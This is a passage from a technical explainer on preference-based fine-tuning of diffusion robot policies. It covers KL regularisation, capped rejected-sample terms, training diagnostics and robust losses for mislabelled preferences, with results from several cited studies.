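$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(\sigma)\right]-\mu\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

and split the divergence into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\sigma)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(\sigma)\right]$$

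The part with $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ doesn't depend on the policy being trained. In the other part, they replace the reference's samples with recorded segments, on the grounds that the reference has learned to imitate the recordings. What remains is the negative log-probability of the dataset, and the ordinary denoising loss bounds it from above. The forward KL penalty therefore amounts to carrying on with the pretraining. Adding it to the entropy-based preference loss gives

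$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\left(-\rho\left[e_\theta^+-e_\theta^-\right]\right)\right]+\mu\,\bar e_\theta$$

where $\bar e_\theta$ is the average denoising error on the dataset and $\rho$ absorbs the number of denoising steps.

In the final version, which they call FKPD, they move the penalty inside the sigmoid and subtract a constant offset $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FKPD}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\left(-\rho\left[e_\theta^+-e_\theta^-+\mu\,\bar e_\theta-b\right]\right)\right]$$

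The aim is to put both terms on the same scale, which makes $\mu$ easier to choose. The offset is meant to keep the sigmoid in its nearly linear range. All the experiments used $\rho=500$ and $b=0$. The weight $\mu$ was 1 for five of the six MetaWorld tasks, 0.1 for the sixth, plate sliding, and 2 for everything outside MetaWorld.

These settings have a consequence that Shan and colleagues don't discuss. With $\rho=500$, even an average error of 0.01 adds 5 to the expression when $\mu=1$. In that range $-\log g$ is almost a straight line, so the loss is roughly $\rho\,(e^+-e^-+\mu\bar e)$. The pairs come from the same dataset as $\bar e$, which makes $\bar e$ about the average of $e^+$ and $e^-$. Substituting this gives

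$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FKPD}}\approx\rho\left[\left(1+\frac{\mu}{2}\right)e_\theta^+-\left(1-\frac{\mu}{2}\right)e_\theta^-\right]$$

With $\mu=1$, training pulls the policy towards preferred segments three times as strongly as it pushes it away from rejected ones, until the rejected error is about three times the preferred error and the loss begins to flatten. With $\mu=2$, the rejected error drops out and the method comes close to plain imitation of the preferred segments. The approximation also fits the surprisingly small effect of $\rho$ on door opening, where the success rates with $\rho$ at 10, 500 and 5,000 all lay within five percentage points of each other. If the loss is nearly linear, $\rho$ only multiplies the gradient, and the Adam optimiser that Shan and colleagues used largely cancels such a factor.

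The combined loss also isn't the exact solution of the objective they start from. They obtained the identity $r=\rho\log\pi^*+\rho\log Z$ from a problem with an entropy term and no KL penalty, and added the penalty afterwards. Had the forward KL been in the problem from the beginning, without the entropy term, setting the derivative to zero would have given

$$r(\sigma)=\lambda-\mu\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\sigma)}{\pi^*(\sigma)}$$

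where $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The Bradley–Terry scores would then contain probability ratios instead of log-probabilities.

The difference can be substantial. Suppose 80% of people prefer left, half the recordings go each way, $\rho=0.5$ and $\mu=1$. The answers imply a reward difference of $\ln 4\approx1.39$, and the best policy for the stated objective goes left 76% of the time. Minimising the preference loss plus the penalty gives a policy that goes left 62% of the time, while the preference loss alone gives 94%. The combination is a sensible compromise between fitting preferences and imitating data, but $\mu$ doesn't have the precise meaning it has in the objective, so developers have to choose it by experiment.

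### What happened on six tasks

Shan and colleagues first compared the two penalties on points in a plane. The initial model generated several clusters of points, and a script labelled points further towards the upper right as preferred. Training with the reference-based loss produced many points outside all the clusters, whereas the forward KL version mostly produced points inside the clusters with higher rewards.

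This picture illustrates the problem, but it doesn't distinguish the effects of the approximation from those of the objective. For a round Gaussian cluster with standard deviation $s$ and a reward that grows by 1 per unit of distance in a fixed direction, the exact reverse KL solution moves the centre by $s^2/\beta$. If $\beta$ is small enough, the objective's exact solution lies outside the original cluster.

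The main comparison used three MetaWorld tasks and three simulated locomotion tasks. The table gives the relative change in success rate or total reward from the start to the end of preference training, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Forward KL | Reference-based loss | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Drawer opening | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Button pressing | +59% | +61% | −100% |
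| Walking | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopping | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| Running | +15% | −45% | −101% |

The clearest result is in the "neither" column, where performance fell on every task and often collapsed completely. The training loss for that column was derived from an objective with an entropy term, so the term evidently gave no practical protection. The error curves are consistent with the table. Both errors rose noticeably under the reference-based loss but stayed near their pretrained values under the forward KL.

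The comparison between the forward KL and the reference policy is less clear. The two did equally well on button pressing, and the reference-based result for running had a standard error of 54 points. The appendix lists the weights for the forward KL method but no separate scale for the reference-based loss, so it is hard to tell whether both were tuned equally. The locomotion tasks also used $\mu=2$, so the comparison there may mostly be between imitating the preferred segments and training on a pairwise loss.

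### Why reference-based losses have worked elsewhere

Robot studies from 2026 report more success with a reference policy. Luu and colleagues improved both diffusion and flow-matching policies on simulated manipulation tasks using the reference-based loss without a forward KL term. In the cloth-folding experiments of *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, policies trained with a reference-based pairwise loss scored higher in 5 of 9 settings than policies trained on the preferred demonstrations with the ordinary diffusion loss. This is weak support, because each setting had ten runs per policy and the scores varied widely.

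The same experiments included a loss that scores each demonstration separately against the reference, much like the one Xia and colleagues used for takeovers. It beat ordinary training in 8 of 9 settings, and a version that also gives more weight to good and bad demonstrations with similar camera images did so in all 9. Under such a loss, a preferred demonstration counts as a success only if the policy's error on it falls, not if the error on a rejected demonstration rises. This may be why these losses were more reliable, although weighting by similarity also helped the pairwise loss, which then beat ordinary training in 7 settings.

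Several differences could explain why a reference was enough in some studies and not in others:

- **The preferred data.** The cloth-folding policies learned from human demonstrations of the desired fold, and Luu and colleagues included about 120 expert demonstrations for most tasks. The locomotion recordings came from agents that were still learning, so even a preferred segment could show poor behaviour.
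- **The labels.** With the same loss and a starting success rate of about 40%, Luu and colleagues reached 97% on a lifting task with their final labels, but only 21% to 32% with two cruder scoring rules.
- **The stopping point.** Shan and colleagues measured performance after a fixed 400,000 steps. The cloth-folding study trained for 100,000 and kept the checkpoint with the largest gap between preferred and rejected scores. That rule can't detect a rise in both errors, but the shorter training would have left less time for one.

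No study has varied these factors one at a time. It seems that a reference-based loss can work when good data and labels move the policy in a useful direction early in training, but that nothing in the loss makes the policy stop changing after that.

### Holding both scores near the reference

Wu and colleagues' full loss deals with the problem more directly, with a proximal term that pulls both scores towards zero, where the policy's errors equal the reference's. With this term, the loss reaches its minimum at finite scores even if every label is certain. For one pair, the minimum is at scores of about 0.76 and −0.76, which imply a preference probability of 0.82.

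The comparison on the cosmetics task shows why imitating the corrections isn't a full substitute. Adding imitation to the plain pairwise loss stopped it from collapsing and kept the preferred score high. But the rejected score still diverged because imitation acted only on the preferred chunk, which may be why this combination did slightly worse than imitation alone. With the proximal term and no imitation, success was 88% from familiar positions and 81% from unfamiliar ones. Adding imitation raised these to 94% and 91%, probably because the proximal term only stops the policy from drifting and doesn't pull it towards the human's action.

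The forward KL term in Shan and colleagues' method trains the policy to imitate the whole dataset, including the rejected segments. This keeps the error on those segments from growing without bound, but it also pushes the policy towards behaviour the user rejected. The proximal term, by contrast, only discourages large changes in the policy's score on the rejected action.

Neither method evaluates actions outside the data. Wu and colleagues based their loss on a language-model loss that has an extra score for all other possible responses taken together. They prove that this score is zero for continuous actions, since any two exact actions have zero probability and everything else has probability one under both policies. The proof is correct, but it means the loss doesn't depend on whether the remaining probability lies near good actions or inside the box.

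### Entropy bonuses, moving references and weaker penalties

Researchers have tested other forms of regularisation mainly on image generators. The mathematics also applies to robot policies, but the experimental results may not, because a robot has to continue from whatever state a strange action puts it in, whereas a strange image can be discarded.

Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, added an explicit entropy bonus to the reference-based objective. With $\kappa$ for its weight relative to the KL penalty, the best policy becomes

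$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{1/(1+\kappa)}\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta(1+\kappa)}\right)$$

The exponent flattens the reference policy, making unlikely actions more likely. Suppose the reference goes left 90% of the time, right 9.9% and into the box 0.1%. With $\kappa=3$, one of the values Shekhar and colleagues used, and equal rewards for all three actions, the policy would go left 57% of the time, right 33% and into the box 10%. The bonus makes the policy go right more often, but it also makes collisions 100 times as common.

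In the denoising-error loss, the bonus gives the policy's errors $1+\kappa$ times the weight of the reference's errors. The loss still depends only on differences and can fall while both errors rise.

The bonus did help with images. Training with D3PO reduced the average pixel difference between images generated for the same prompt from 0.37 to 0.25, but with the bonus it fell only to 0.31. The bonus also delayed or prevented a failure in which an automatic judge's scores kept rising while the images became noisy and repetitive. Shekhar and colleagues did not see that failure with Diffusion-DPO, which trained on a large fixed set of human comparisons. The bonus may therefore matter most when a model keeps generating new examples for an automatic judge.

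The reference can also be updated during training. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, suspected that a fixed reference keeps image models too close to their starting point. They replaced it with the current model every 16, 32 or 64 training steps. Each replacement resets the scores to zero, so pairs that the model had already learned affect its training again, at half the maximum strength. Without a limit, the prediction errors kept growing and image quality collapsed, fastest when the reference was replaced most often.

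They then froze the reference once it had moved a set distance from the pretrained model. They describe this distance as an approximate reverse KL but calculate it from the rise in denoising error on a sample of preferred images. In practice it works more like a forward KL, and it directly tracks the failure in question. With the limit, updating the reference raised an automatic preference score from 21.36 to 21.88. Lowering $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 gave 21.26, and raising the learning rate fivefold gave 19.75, so the gain didn't come simply from letting the model move faster.

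Zhang and Xiang (2025), in *Diffusion Preference Alignment via Attenuated Kullback–Leibler Regularization*, changed the shape of the penalty instead. Let $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They multiply the usual KL penalty by a coefficient $\eta$ and add a term that grows with a power of $z$, which changes the score to

$$u=\beta\left(\eta\log z+c\,z^n\right)$$

The power term dominates when $z$ is large and almost vanishes when $z$ is small, leaving only the logarithm, with weight $\eta$. Training on a loss based on this score should therefore do less to keep lowering the probability of rejected outputs and more to raise that of preferred ones. For example, with $\eta=c=0.5$ and $n=1$, once training has doubled the preferred output's probability and halved the rejected one's, a further one per cent change in the preferred probability moves the score twice as much as the same change in the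 rejected one.

Human raters preferred the resulting images to Diffusion-DPO's in 73% of comparisons on one set of prompts. However, Zhang and Xiang's formula for denoising errors contains a separate exponential of each error, which doesn't follow from the score above, so the result is stronger evidence for their training recipe than for this explanation of it.

### Setting the weights

The first decision is which data to imitate during preference training, because it affects the policy more than the exact weight on imitation does. The whole dataset is a good choice if every recorded behaviour is acceptable and users merely like some of it better. If the rejected behaviour is dangerous or something the user never wants, such as a rightward pass, imitating it works against the preference. It then makes more sense to imitate only the preferred data and use a proximal term to keep the rejected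 score near the reference.

For the forward KL version with the penalty inside the sigmoid, $\mu=1$ is a reasonable start. On door opening, Shan and colleagues got success rates of 84% with $\mu=1$, 77% with 1.25 and 78% with 0.75. Results also varied much more between runs with 0.75. Values near 2 turn the method into imitation of the preferred half, which is worth running as a baseline. These numbers don't apply if the penalty is outside the sigmoid. Its strength then has to be compared with that of the preference term, which can be as large as $B$ on a wrongly ordered pair. With $B=500$ and $\mu=1$, the preference term can push the rejected error up 1,000 times as hard as the penalty pushes it down.

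The scale $B$ determines how large a change in error counts as a clear preference. A gap of $1/B$ gives a probability of 0.73, and a gap of $3/B$ gives 0.95. A developer can measure the policy's typical denoising error, decide how much of a change would be tolerable, and set $B$ so that this change gives a probability of about 0.95. Copying $B$ from another paper is risky because some papers include the number of denoising steps in it and others multiply by that number separately. The cloth-folding study used 10 and the image studies used 1,000 or more, but these values may not be directly comparable.

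The weight on an explicit entropy bonus should normally start at zero on a robot. A bonus could be useful if the policy has settled on one of two routes and the next round of data needs to include both, provided that a separate safety check blocks dangerous actions.

The reference can stay fixed within a round of training. Wu and colleagues replace it between rounds, when new corrections have arrived, which is much less frequent than the updates that made image models diverge. A useful check before each replacement is to compare the new policy's denoising error on held-out good demonstrations with that of the original pretrained policy. If the error has risen substantially, keeping the older reference is safer.

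## Running the training and recognising failure

Direct preference training adds only a few lines of code to an ordinary imitation-learning program. Noticing when training goes wrong is harder, because the loss can keep falling while the robot gets worse.

### The training loop

This pseudocode trains a diffusion policy on pairs of segments, using a reference policy and continued imitation.

```
pretrain the policy on demonstrations with the denoising loss
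reference = frozen copy of the policy

for each training step:
    for each preference pair in a random batch:
        k = random noise level
        gain[preferred] = gain[rejected] = 0
        for each non-overlapping action chunk i:
            noise = fresh Gaussian noise
            for side in (preferred, rejected):
                noisy = mix(chunk i of side, noise, k)
                gain[side] += error(reference, noisy) - error(policy, noisy)
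        pair_loss = -log g(B * (gain[preferred] - gain[rejected]))
    loss = average pair_loss + mu * denoising loss on good data
    clip the gradient and update the policy

    every few thousand steps:
        log errors and ranking accuracy on held-out pairs
        run the policy on the task and save a checkpoint
```

The gain is positive if the policy predicts the noise better than the reference does. A loss without a reference omits the reference's error. For a flow-matching policy, the velocity error replaces the noise error, and a time $\tau$ is drawn instead of a noise level. Gradient clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a set limit, so that one unusual batch can't move the policy far.

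The last step, running the policy, takes the longest. Shan and colleagues ran 200 test episodes after every 5,000 of their 400,000 training steps, or 16,000 episodes per training run. That is feasible in simulation, but a physical arm that needs a minute per attempt would take 11 days. On real hardware, developers have to use the logs to choose a few checkpoints to test.

### Why the policy and the reference need the same noise

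The denoising error depends heavily on which noise the program draws. Suppose the error on one action varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.10, for both the policy and the reference. If each network gets a separate noise draw, the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 0.14. If both get the same noisy action and their errors have a correlation of 0.99, that standard deviation drops to 0.014. Matching that precision with separate draws would take 100 times as many samples.

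For a given draw, the reference affects only how much a pair counts, so separate noise makes this weight largely random. The earlier pair, with a scale of 10 and a logit of 0.8, should have a weight of 0.31 (one minus the implied preference probability). If the logit is one standard deviation too high or too low, the weight becomes 0.06 or 0.77 with separate noise, compared with 0.27 or 0.35 with shared noise.

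*LLaDA 1.5* (2025) uses the same technique for a language model that generates text by filling in masked words. The policy and the reference receive the same randomly masked text, which reduces the variance of the difference between their estimates without requiring extra samples. The proof assumes that these estimates are positively correlated, which is plausible as long as the policy still resembles the reference it started from.

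Sharing the noise also helps check the code. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so every logit should be exactly zero and the average pair loss exactly $\ln 2\approx0.693$. Any other value suggests a bug, such as different noise levels for the two networks. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would also make their outputs differ unless it is off or identical in both.

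### Published settings

| Setting | Shan and colleagues, MetaWorld | Luu and colleagues, GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Segment length | 64 steps | 160 steps |
| Preference pairs | 10,000 or about 3.1 million per task | 47,878 over ten tasks |
| Scale of the loss | 500 | 0.015 |
| Discount | None | 0.999 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002, falling to 0.000001 | 0.0001, with warm-up and decay |
| Batch size | 32 | 48 pairs |
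| Training steps | 400,000 | 8,000 |
| Hardware | RTX 4090 server, 3 hours | Four A100 cards |

**Segment length.** Luu and colleagues varied the segment length on a simulated task in which an arm places a square nut on a rod. The success rate was 54% with segments of 100 steps, 71% with 150 and 72% with 200. They suggest that short segments capture trivial movements instead of meaningful parts of the task. Because the loss adds up the gains of all chunks in a segment, doubling the length can roughly double the logit. A developer who lengthens the segments should reduce the scale in proportion.

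Scoring only non-overlapping chunks saves memory. Segments drawn at random start at different points in an episode, so the boundaries between chunks vary during training. For GR00T, Luu and colleagues also reduced computation by training only the part of the model that outputs actions. They froze the part that processes images and instructions, so they could compute its outputs once and reuse them.

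**Number of pairs.** The GR00T pairs came from 100,000 candidates. Both segments in a pair had to start at nearly the same level of progress through the task, which avoids comparing an arm that has just started with one that is almost finished. Luu and colleagues dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, which were of little use. Vatsa and colleagues used far fewer pairs, made by combining every preferred trajectory with every rejected one. On a block-pushing task, 10 such pairs raised the share of attempts that pushed the blocks in the preferred way from about 20% to 76%. Training only had to make this behaviour more common, because the pretrained policy already showed it in some attempts.

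A discount of 0.999 has little effect at these segment lengths. If it applies per environment step, the last step of a 160-step segment still has 85% of the weight of the first.

Vatsa and colleagues varied $\beta$, which multiplies the log-ratios, on a task where the arm passes an obstacle on the left or right, with 20% of the labels deliberately reversed. With $\beta=1$, the gradient faded so early that the policy kept to its old route. With very small values, the updates were so aggressive that the arm moved less smoothly and collided with things. They settled on 0.1 for this task and for block pushing, but used 0.005 for three others. *Reg-DPO* (2025) reports a related problem in video generators, where a larger $\beta$ strengthened the preference gradient at first but made it decline more sharply, so its size oscillated and training became unstable. A developer should try several values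 for each new task, spaced by factors of ten.

### What to log

Four measurements reveal most failures: the denoising error on preferred segments, the error on rejected segments, the share of pairs the policy ranks correctly, and task success. Shan and colleagues count a pair as correctly ranked if the preferred segment has the lower error. If training uses a reference, a pair can instead count as correctly ranked if the preferred segment has the larger gain over the reference. This second criterion is undefined before the first update, when all gains are zero.

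It helps to set aside a few hundred pairs and fix their noise and noise levels in advance, so that any change in error between two checkpoints comes from the policy and not from new random draws. Recording the errors separately for high and low noise levels also helps, because an average can hide damage at high noise levels, where the policy chooses between routes.

| Preferred error | Rejected error | Ranking accuracy | Task success | Likely meaning |
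|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady or falling | Slightly higher | Rising | Rising | Training is working |
| Rising | Rising faster | Rising | Falling | The policy is losing its pretrained skill |
| Steady or falling | Rising without limit | Rising | Flat or falling | The push away from rejected behaviour is too strong |
| Steady | Steady | Flat | Flat | The updates are too weak, or the gradient has faded |
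| Steady | Slightly higher | Rising | Flat | The labels or segments don't capture what decides success |

The second row is the most important. It matches Shan and colleagues' runs without regularisation, in which the ranking accuracy alone would have suggested that training was going well. The remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the preferred error rose and add imitation or a limit on the rejected term. Lowering the learning rate alone may only delay the damage.

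The third row matches what happened when Wu and colleagues combined the plain pairwise loss with imitation. The problem was visible only in the rejected score. The two errors therefore need separate curves, since a plot of the gap between them looks much the same in the first three rows.

When nothing changes, as in the fourth row, the logits show why. If they are large and positive, the loss has flattened and the scale is probably too high. If they are close to zero and the loss is still near 0.693, the policy has hardly moved, so the learning rate may be too low or the pairs may contradict each other. If the scale is very small, however, the loss stays near 0.693 even when training works.

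If accuracy rises on the training pairs but not on the held-out ones, the policy is memorising individual comparisons. Using more varied pairs or stopping earlier should help more than changing the loss.

### Capping the rejected term

In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed set of fixes for unstable training. Their method steers a policy by training on its preferred attempts and then amplifying the difference from its ordinary behaviour. To compare it with direct preference training, they built a version of Diffusion-DPO that collects new attempts in every round. The plain Diffusion-DPO loss was unstable because training could lower it by increasing the error on rejected samples instead of improving the preferred ones.

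They define two changes in error since the start of the round:

$$\Delta^+=e_{\text{ref}}^+-e_\theta^+,\qquad \Delta^-=e_\theta^--e_{\text{ref}}^-$$

Both are positive when training moves the policy in the intended direction. The plain loss uses their sum. Rho and colleagues limit the contribution of the second one to $\kappa=0.02$ and penalise anything beyond that:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g\left(\beta\left[\Delta^++\min(\Delta^-,\kappa)\right]\right)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{SmoothL1}\left(\max(\Delta^--\kappa,0)\right)\right]$$

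Both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are set to 1. The SmoothL1 penalty grows quadratically for small values and linearly for large ones.

Suppose both errors rise by 0.10. In the plain loss the two changes cancel, so the loss stays at 0.693. With the cap, the expression in the inner brackets is $-0.10+0.02=-0.08$ and the preference loss rises to 0.734, so reversing the damage would now lower the loss. The penalty adds only about 0.003, if SmoothL1 has its usual threshold of 1. Most of the protection therefore comes from the cap, and the penalty weakly pulls the rejected error back.

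The cap has to suit the scale. If the reference's error on the preferred action is 0.05, the best possible logit under these settings is $0.05+0.02=0.07$, a preference probability of only 0.52. The loss can't fall below 0.659, and every pair keeps close to half of the maximum weight, however well the policy ranks it. Training then mostly imitates preferred samples, with a small, capped push away from rejected ones. With a scale of 500, the same cap would let the rejected term add up to 10 to the logit, enough to flatten the loss almost completely before the cap takes effect.

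### Renewing the reference and the data

At the start of each round, Rho and colleagues continue from the latest policy and freeze a copy of it as the new reference, which resets both changes in error to zero. This lets the policy keep moving towards behaviour that the original policy rarely showed, but the limit of 0.02 then applies to each round separately. After ten rounds, the error on a type of rejected behaviour could be 0.2 above its original value without exceeding the limit in any round.

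They collect 50 labelled attempts per round. One collection holds up to 40 good episodes from the top 40% of the successful attempts, and another holds up to 50 bad episodes from the lowest-ranked attempts. When a collection is full, new episodes replace the oldest. If 45 of 50 attempts succeed, 18 enter the good collection, so its contents change completely in a little over two rounds.

Each training pair combines a good sample and a bad sample chosen at random. This is simple and produces many pairs, but the two samples usually come from different states, so the normalising constant doesn't cancel. The ranking can also go out of date. If the policy improves quickly, a bad attempt from the latest round may be better than a good one from two rounds earlier, and the policy then learns the wrong preference. Small collections limit this problem because old episodes soon drop out.

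Rho and colleagues also clip the gradient norm at 1.0 and keep a running average of the policy's weights, which smooths fluctuations between updates. They report that the measures together made training substantially more stable. Because they introduced the measures together, it is unclear which mattered most.

Wu and colleagues protect older skills by mixing older data into each batch. In the first round, 80% of a batch comes from the new corrections and 20% from the original demonstrations. In later rounds, 70% comes from the newest corrections, 15% from earlier rounds and 15% from the demonstrations. The older corrections keep the policy from repeating mistakes it has already unlearned. A policy trained only on its latest failures could forget the parts of the task where it no longer fails.

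### Weakening the push from rejected behaviour

For GR00T, Luu and colleagues gave the rejected segment a quarter weight, so the loss increases when both errors rise by the same amount, whereas in the unweighted version it would stay the same. If the error on every preferred and rejected chunk rises by 0.1, for example, the preferred side lowers the logit by four times as much as the rejected side raises it. When both errors are rising, the loss falls only if the rejected error rises more than four times as fast as the preferred error.

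Their clip of 0.2 on each chunk's term keeps any single chunk from dominating the sum. If the clip applies before the scale of 0.015, the logit for ten chunks can't exceed about 0.04. As in the method of Rho and colleagues, the loss is then nearly linear, and the clip, rather than the curve of the logistic function, limits the change. Anyone copying this should clip only improvements, because a clip in both directions would remove the gradient from a preferred chunk whose error had risen by more than 0.2, which is where the policy needs correcting.

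Researchers working on image generators have proposed limits that adjust during training. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) attributes the instability to the squared error. Its gradient with respect to the network's prediction is proportional to the size of the prediction's mistake, so it shrinks as predictions on preferred samples improve and grows as predictions on rejected samples get worse. If the squared error is 0.25 on the preferred sample and 1.00 on the rejected one, the rejected gradient is twice as long as the preferred one. The paper proposes keeping the rejected gradient's direction but limiting its length to that of the preferred gradient.

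Equal lengths don't guarantee that the preferred error falls, because both gradients change the same network. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's weights, and let $c$ be the strength of the push away from the rejected sample. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the preferred error by approximately

$$-\eta\left(\|h^+\|^2-c\,h^+\!\cdot h^-\right)$$

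If the two gradients point in similar directions, raising the rejected error also raises the preferred one. Suppose the preferred gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. With $c=1$, the expression equals $+0.2\eta$, so the update makes the preferred action less likely, as measured by its error. Keeping $c$ below 0.83 prevents this in this example.

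*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) bases its safeguard on this idea and scales the rejected gradient according to how closely it aligns with the preferred one. The guarantee holds only for small steps, and the alignment estimate can be noisy. The safeguard also protects only the preferred error. When the two gradients don't conflict, the rejected error can still grow without limit, so a robot policy might need a cap on it as well.

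Preference training can also lower the probability a language model gives to both answers, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the instability to oversized updates on rejected answers to which the model already gives a low probability. Its method gives a rejected answer less weight as that answer's probability falls. The cap used by Rho and colleagues has a similar effect because it stops training from raising the rejected error further once it has risen far enough. However, developers can read a language model's probabilities directly and see which answers gained the lost probability. With a diffusion policy, a rising error shows that something has changed, but developers have to run the robot to find out what it now does instead.

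## Training on wrong or conflicting labels

Most of the losses described so far assume that every label comes from one user with fixed tastes whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Real labels can violate this assumption when someone presses the wrong button or when the labels come from several people with different tastes. Close calls also produce contradictory labels, but the Bradley–Terry model already allows for those.

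### Near-ties, errors and disagreement

Suppose two leftward passes are almost equally good, and a user would pick the smoother one 55% of the time. Then 45% of the answers favour the other pass, but they aren't mistakes. With enough answers, training with the usual loss settles at an implied probability of 0.55 that the user prefers the smoother pass. Such pairs do little harm, but the policy learns little from them.

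Luu and colleagues dropped pairs with nearly equal progress scores and tested how large a difference to require. Raising this threshold made the remaining labels more accurate but left fewer of them. The policy performed best with a threshold of 0.6. At 0.95 the labels were almost perfect, but performance fell sharply because so little data remained.

Errors are different because they train the policy towards behaviour the user doesn't want. Suppose the user always wants the arm to pass on the left, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. If the policy can learn only the general distinction between left and right, the loss is lowest when the policy's implied probability that the user prefers left is 0.8, so it still learns to favour the left. But a large network can lower the loss further by fitting individual labels, learning to go right in the particular states that appear in the mislabelled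 clips.

If 80% of users want left and 20% want right, the dataset can look the same as one from a single user who mislabels 20% of the pairs. To tell the two cases apart, developers need to record who gave each label and show some pairs to the same person twice. People who contradict themselves are making errors or judging near-ties. If each person is consistent but people disagree with each other, they probably want different things.

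### How one wrong label can exclude the right policy

Vatsa and colleagues designed RoDiF (robust direct fine-tuning) to handle wrong labels. They treat the policies a network can represent as points in a space. Each label divides this space in two, and training keeps the side where policies rank the pair as the label does. If every label is correct, the remaining region always contains the right policy and shrinks around it with each label. A single wrong label permanently removes the right policy from that region.

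For example, suppose the user wants the arm to pass on the left, put the cup down gently and move fast. There are three labels:

1. A leftward pass is better than a rightward one (correct).
2. A gentle placement is better than a rough one (correct).
3. A slow movement is better than a fast one (wrong).

Only a policy that goes left, gently and slowly satisfies all three labels. The right policy satisfies two, so a method that requires all three excludes it.

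Vatsa and colleagues instead assume that at most a fraction $\delta$ of the labels is wrong, and keep every policy that satisfies at least $1-\delta$ of them. This rule guarantees that the correct policy is kept, but it can keep incorrect ones too. With $\delta=1/3$, a policy has to satisfy only two out of three labels, so the rule keeps the correct policy, one that goes right, gently and slowly, and one that goes left, roughly and slowly.

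Ruling out the other policies requires more labels on the same distinctions. Suppose each of the three distinctions has ten labels, one of which is wrong. The right policy then satisfies 27 of the 30 labels. A policy that gets one distinction wrong satisfies only 19, so a threshold of 27 excludes it.

The paper also gives a proof that if any label is wrong, the right policy can't be among those that satisfy the most labels. This result holds only if some policy satisfies every label, including the wrong ones. If two people give opposite answers about the same pair, no policy can satisfy both, and the right policy may still satisfy the most labels.

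### The robust loss

Training needs a gradient, and a count of satisfied labels doesn't have one. Vatsa and colleagues therefore replace each yes-or-no vote with the logistic function $g$. Let $x_{i,t}$ be the logit for environment step $t$ of pair $i$, computed from the recorded denoising chains in their unified decision process. For $M$ pairs of $T$ steps each, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log g\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(x_{i,t})-\nu(1-\delta)MT\right)$$

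where $\nu$ is a scaling factor close to 1. The double sum counts the votes, and the last term is the number of votes required.

The table applies this to the three labels, with one step per pair, $\delta=1/3$ and $\nu=1$. It assumes a logit of 2 for each label that a policy satisfies and −2 for each that it doesn't. The plain loss is the sum of $-\log g(x)$ over the three labels.

| Policy | Labels satisfied | Plain loss | Robust loss |
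|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (all logits are 0) | Undecided | 2.08 | 0.97 |
| Left, gentle, fast (the right policy) | 1 and 2 | 2.38 | 0.75 |
| Right, gentle, slow | 2 and 3 | 2.38 | 0.75 |
| Left, rough, slow | 1 and 3 | 2.38 | 0.75 |
| Left, gentle, slow | All three | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Under the plain loss, the right policy scores worse than no training. Under the robust loss, it scores better than no training, but also fitting the wrong label would lower the loss further. The smooth version therefore reduces the influence of a wrong label without removing it.

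The difference comes from how much weight each loss gives a label. In the plain loss, a label's weight is one minus its implied probability, $1-g(x)$. If the policy has learned to favour left with a logit of 4, a correct label has a weight of 0.018 and a flipped one 0.982, so one flipped label counts as much as 55 correct ones. In the robust loss, the weight is $g(x)(1-g(x))$ times a factor common to all labels. Both labels then get 0.018 times that factor, so the net update follows the majority label.

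The drawback is that the loss no longer reflects how strong a preference is. The vote count keeps rising as the policy favors the majority's choice more strongly, whether that majority is 55% or 95%. The policy can therefore learn firm preferences from near-ties, which the Bradley–Terry model handles well.

The common factor mostly determines when training stops. A batch of 64 pairs with 10 steps each has 640 votes, of which an untrained policy gets 320. With $\delta=0.3$ and $\nu=1$, the required number is 448. The factor stays close to 1 until the policy approaches that number, then drops almost to zero within a few votes. If $\delta$ is smaller than the true share of wrong votes, the policy can't reach the required number by following the correct labels alone, so training keeps pushing it towards the wrong labels. With $\delta=0.8$, the required number is only 128, which an untrained policy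 already exceeds, so by this formula training would hardly begin.

This fits a test on the obstacle task with 20% of labels flipped. The method worked when $\delta$ matched or slightly exceeded 0.2, but not at 0.8, where Vatsa and colleagues say it discards valid trajectories. They also found that dividing the logits by 0.1 did much worse than leaving them unchanged, because it makes the votes almost all-or-nothing and leaves too little gradient.

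Choosing $\delta$ is harder than estimating how often people make mistakes, because the method applies a trajectory's label to every step, and even a correct label can be wrong for some steps. The robust loss can offset some of these errors too, but $\delta$ has to account for them.

*α-DPO* applies a similar idea to image generators. It argues that the usual loss is sensitive to wrong labels because it is equivalent to a forward KL divergence, which is mass-covering. It instead uses a divergence that limits the influence of outliers, and adjusts that divergence during training based on the preferences observed so far.

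### Five simulated tasks with flipped labels

Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five tasks adapted from D3IL, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. Each task allows several ways of succeeding, called modes, and the researchers declared one of them preferred:

- **Avoiding:** reach a finish line past six obstacles, passing on the left.
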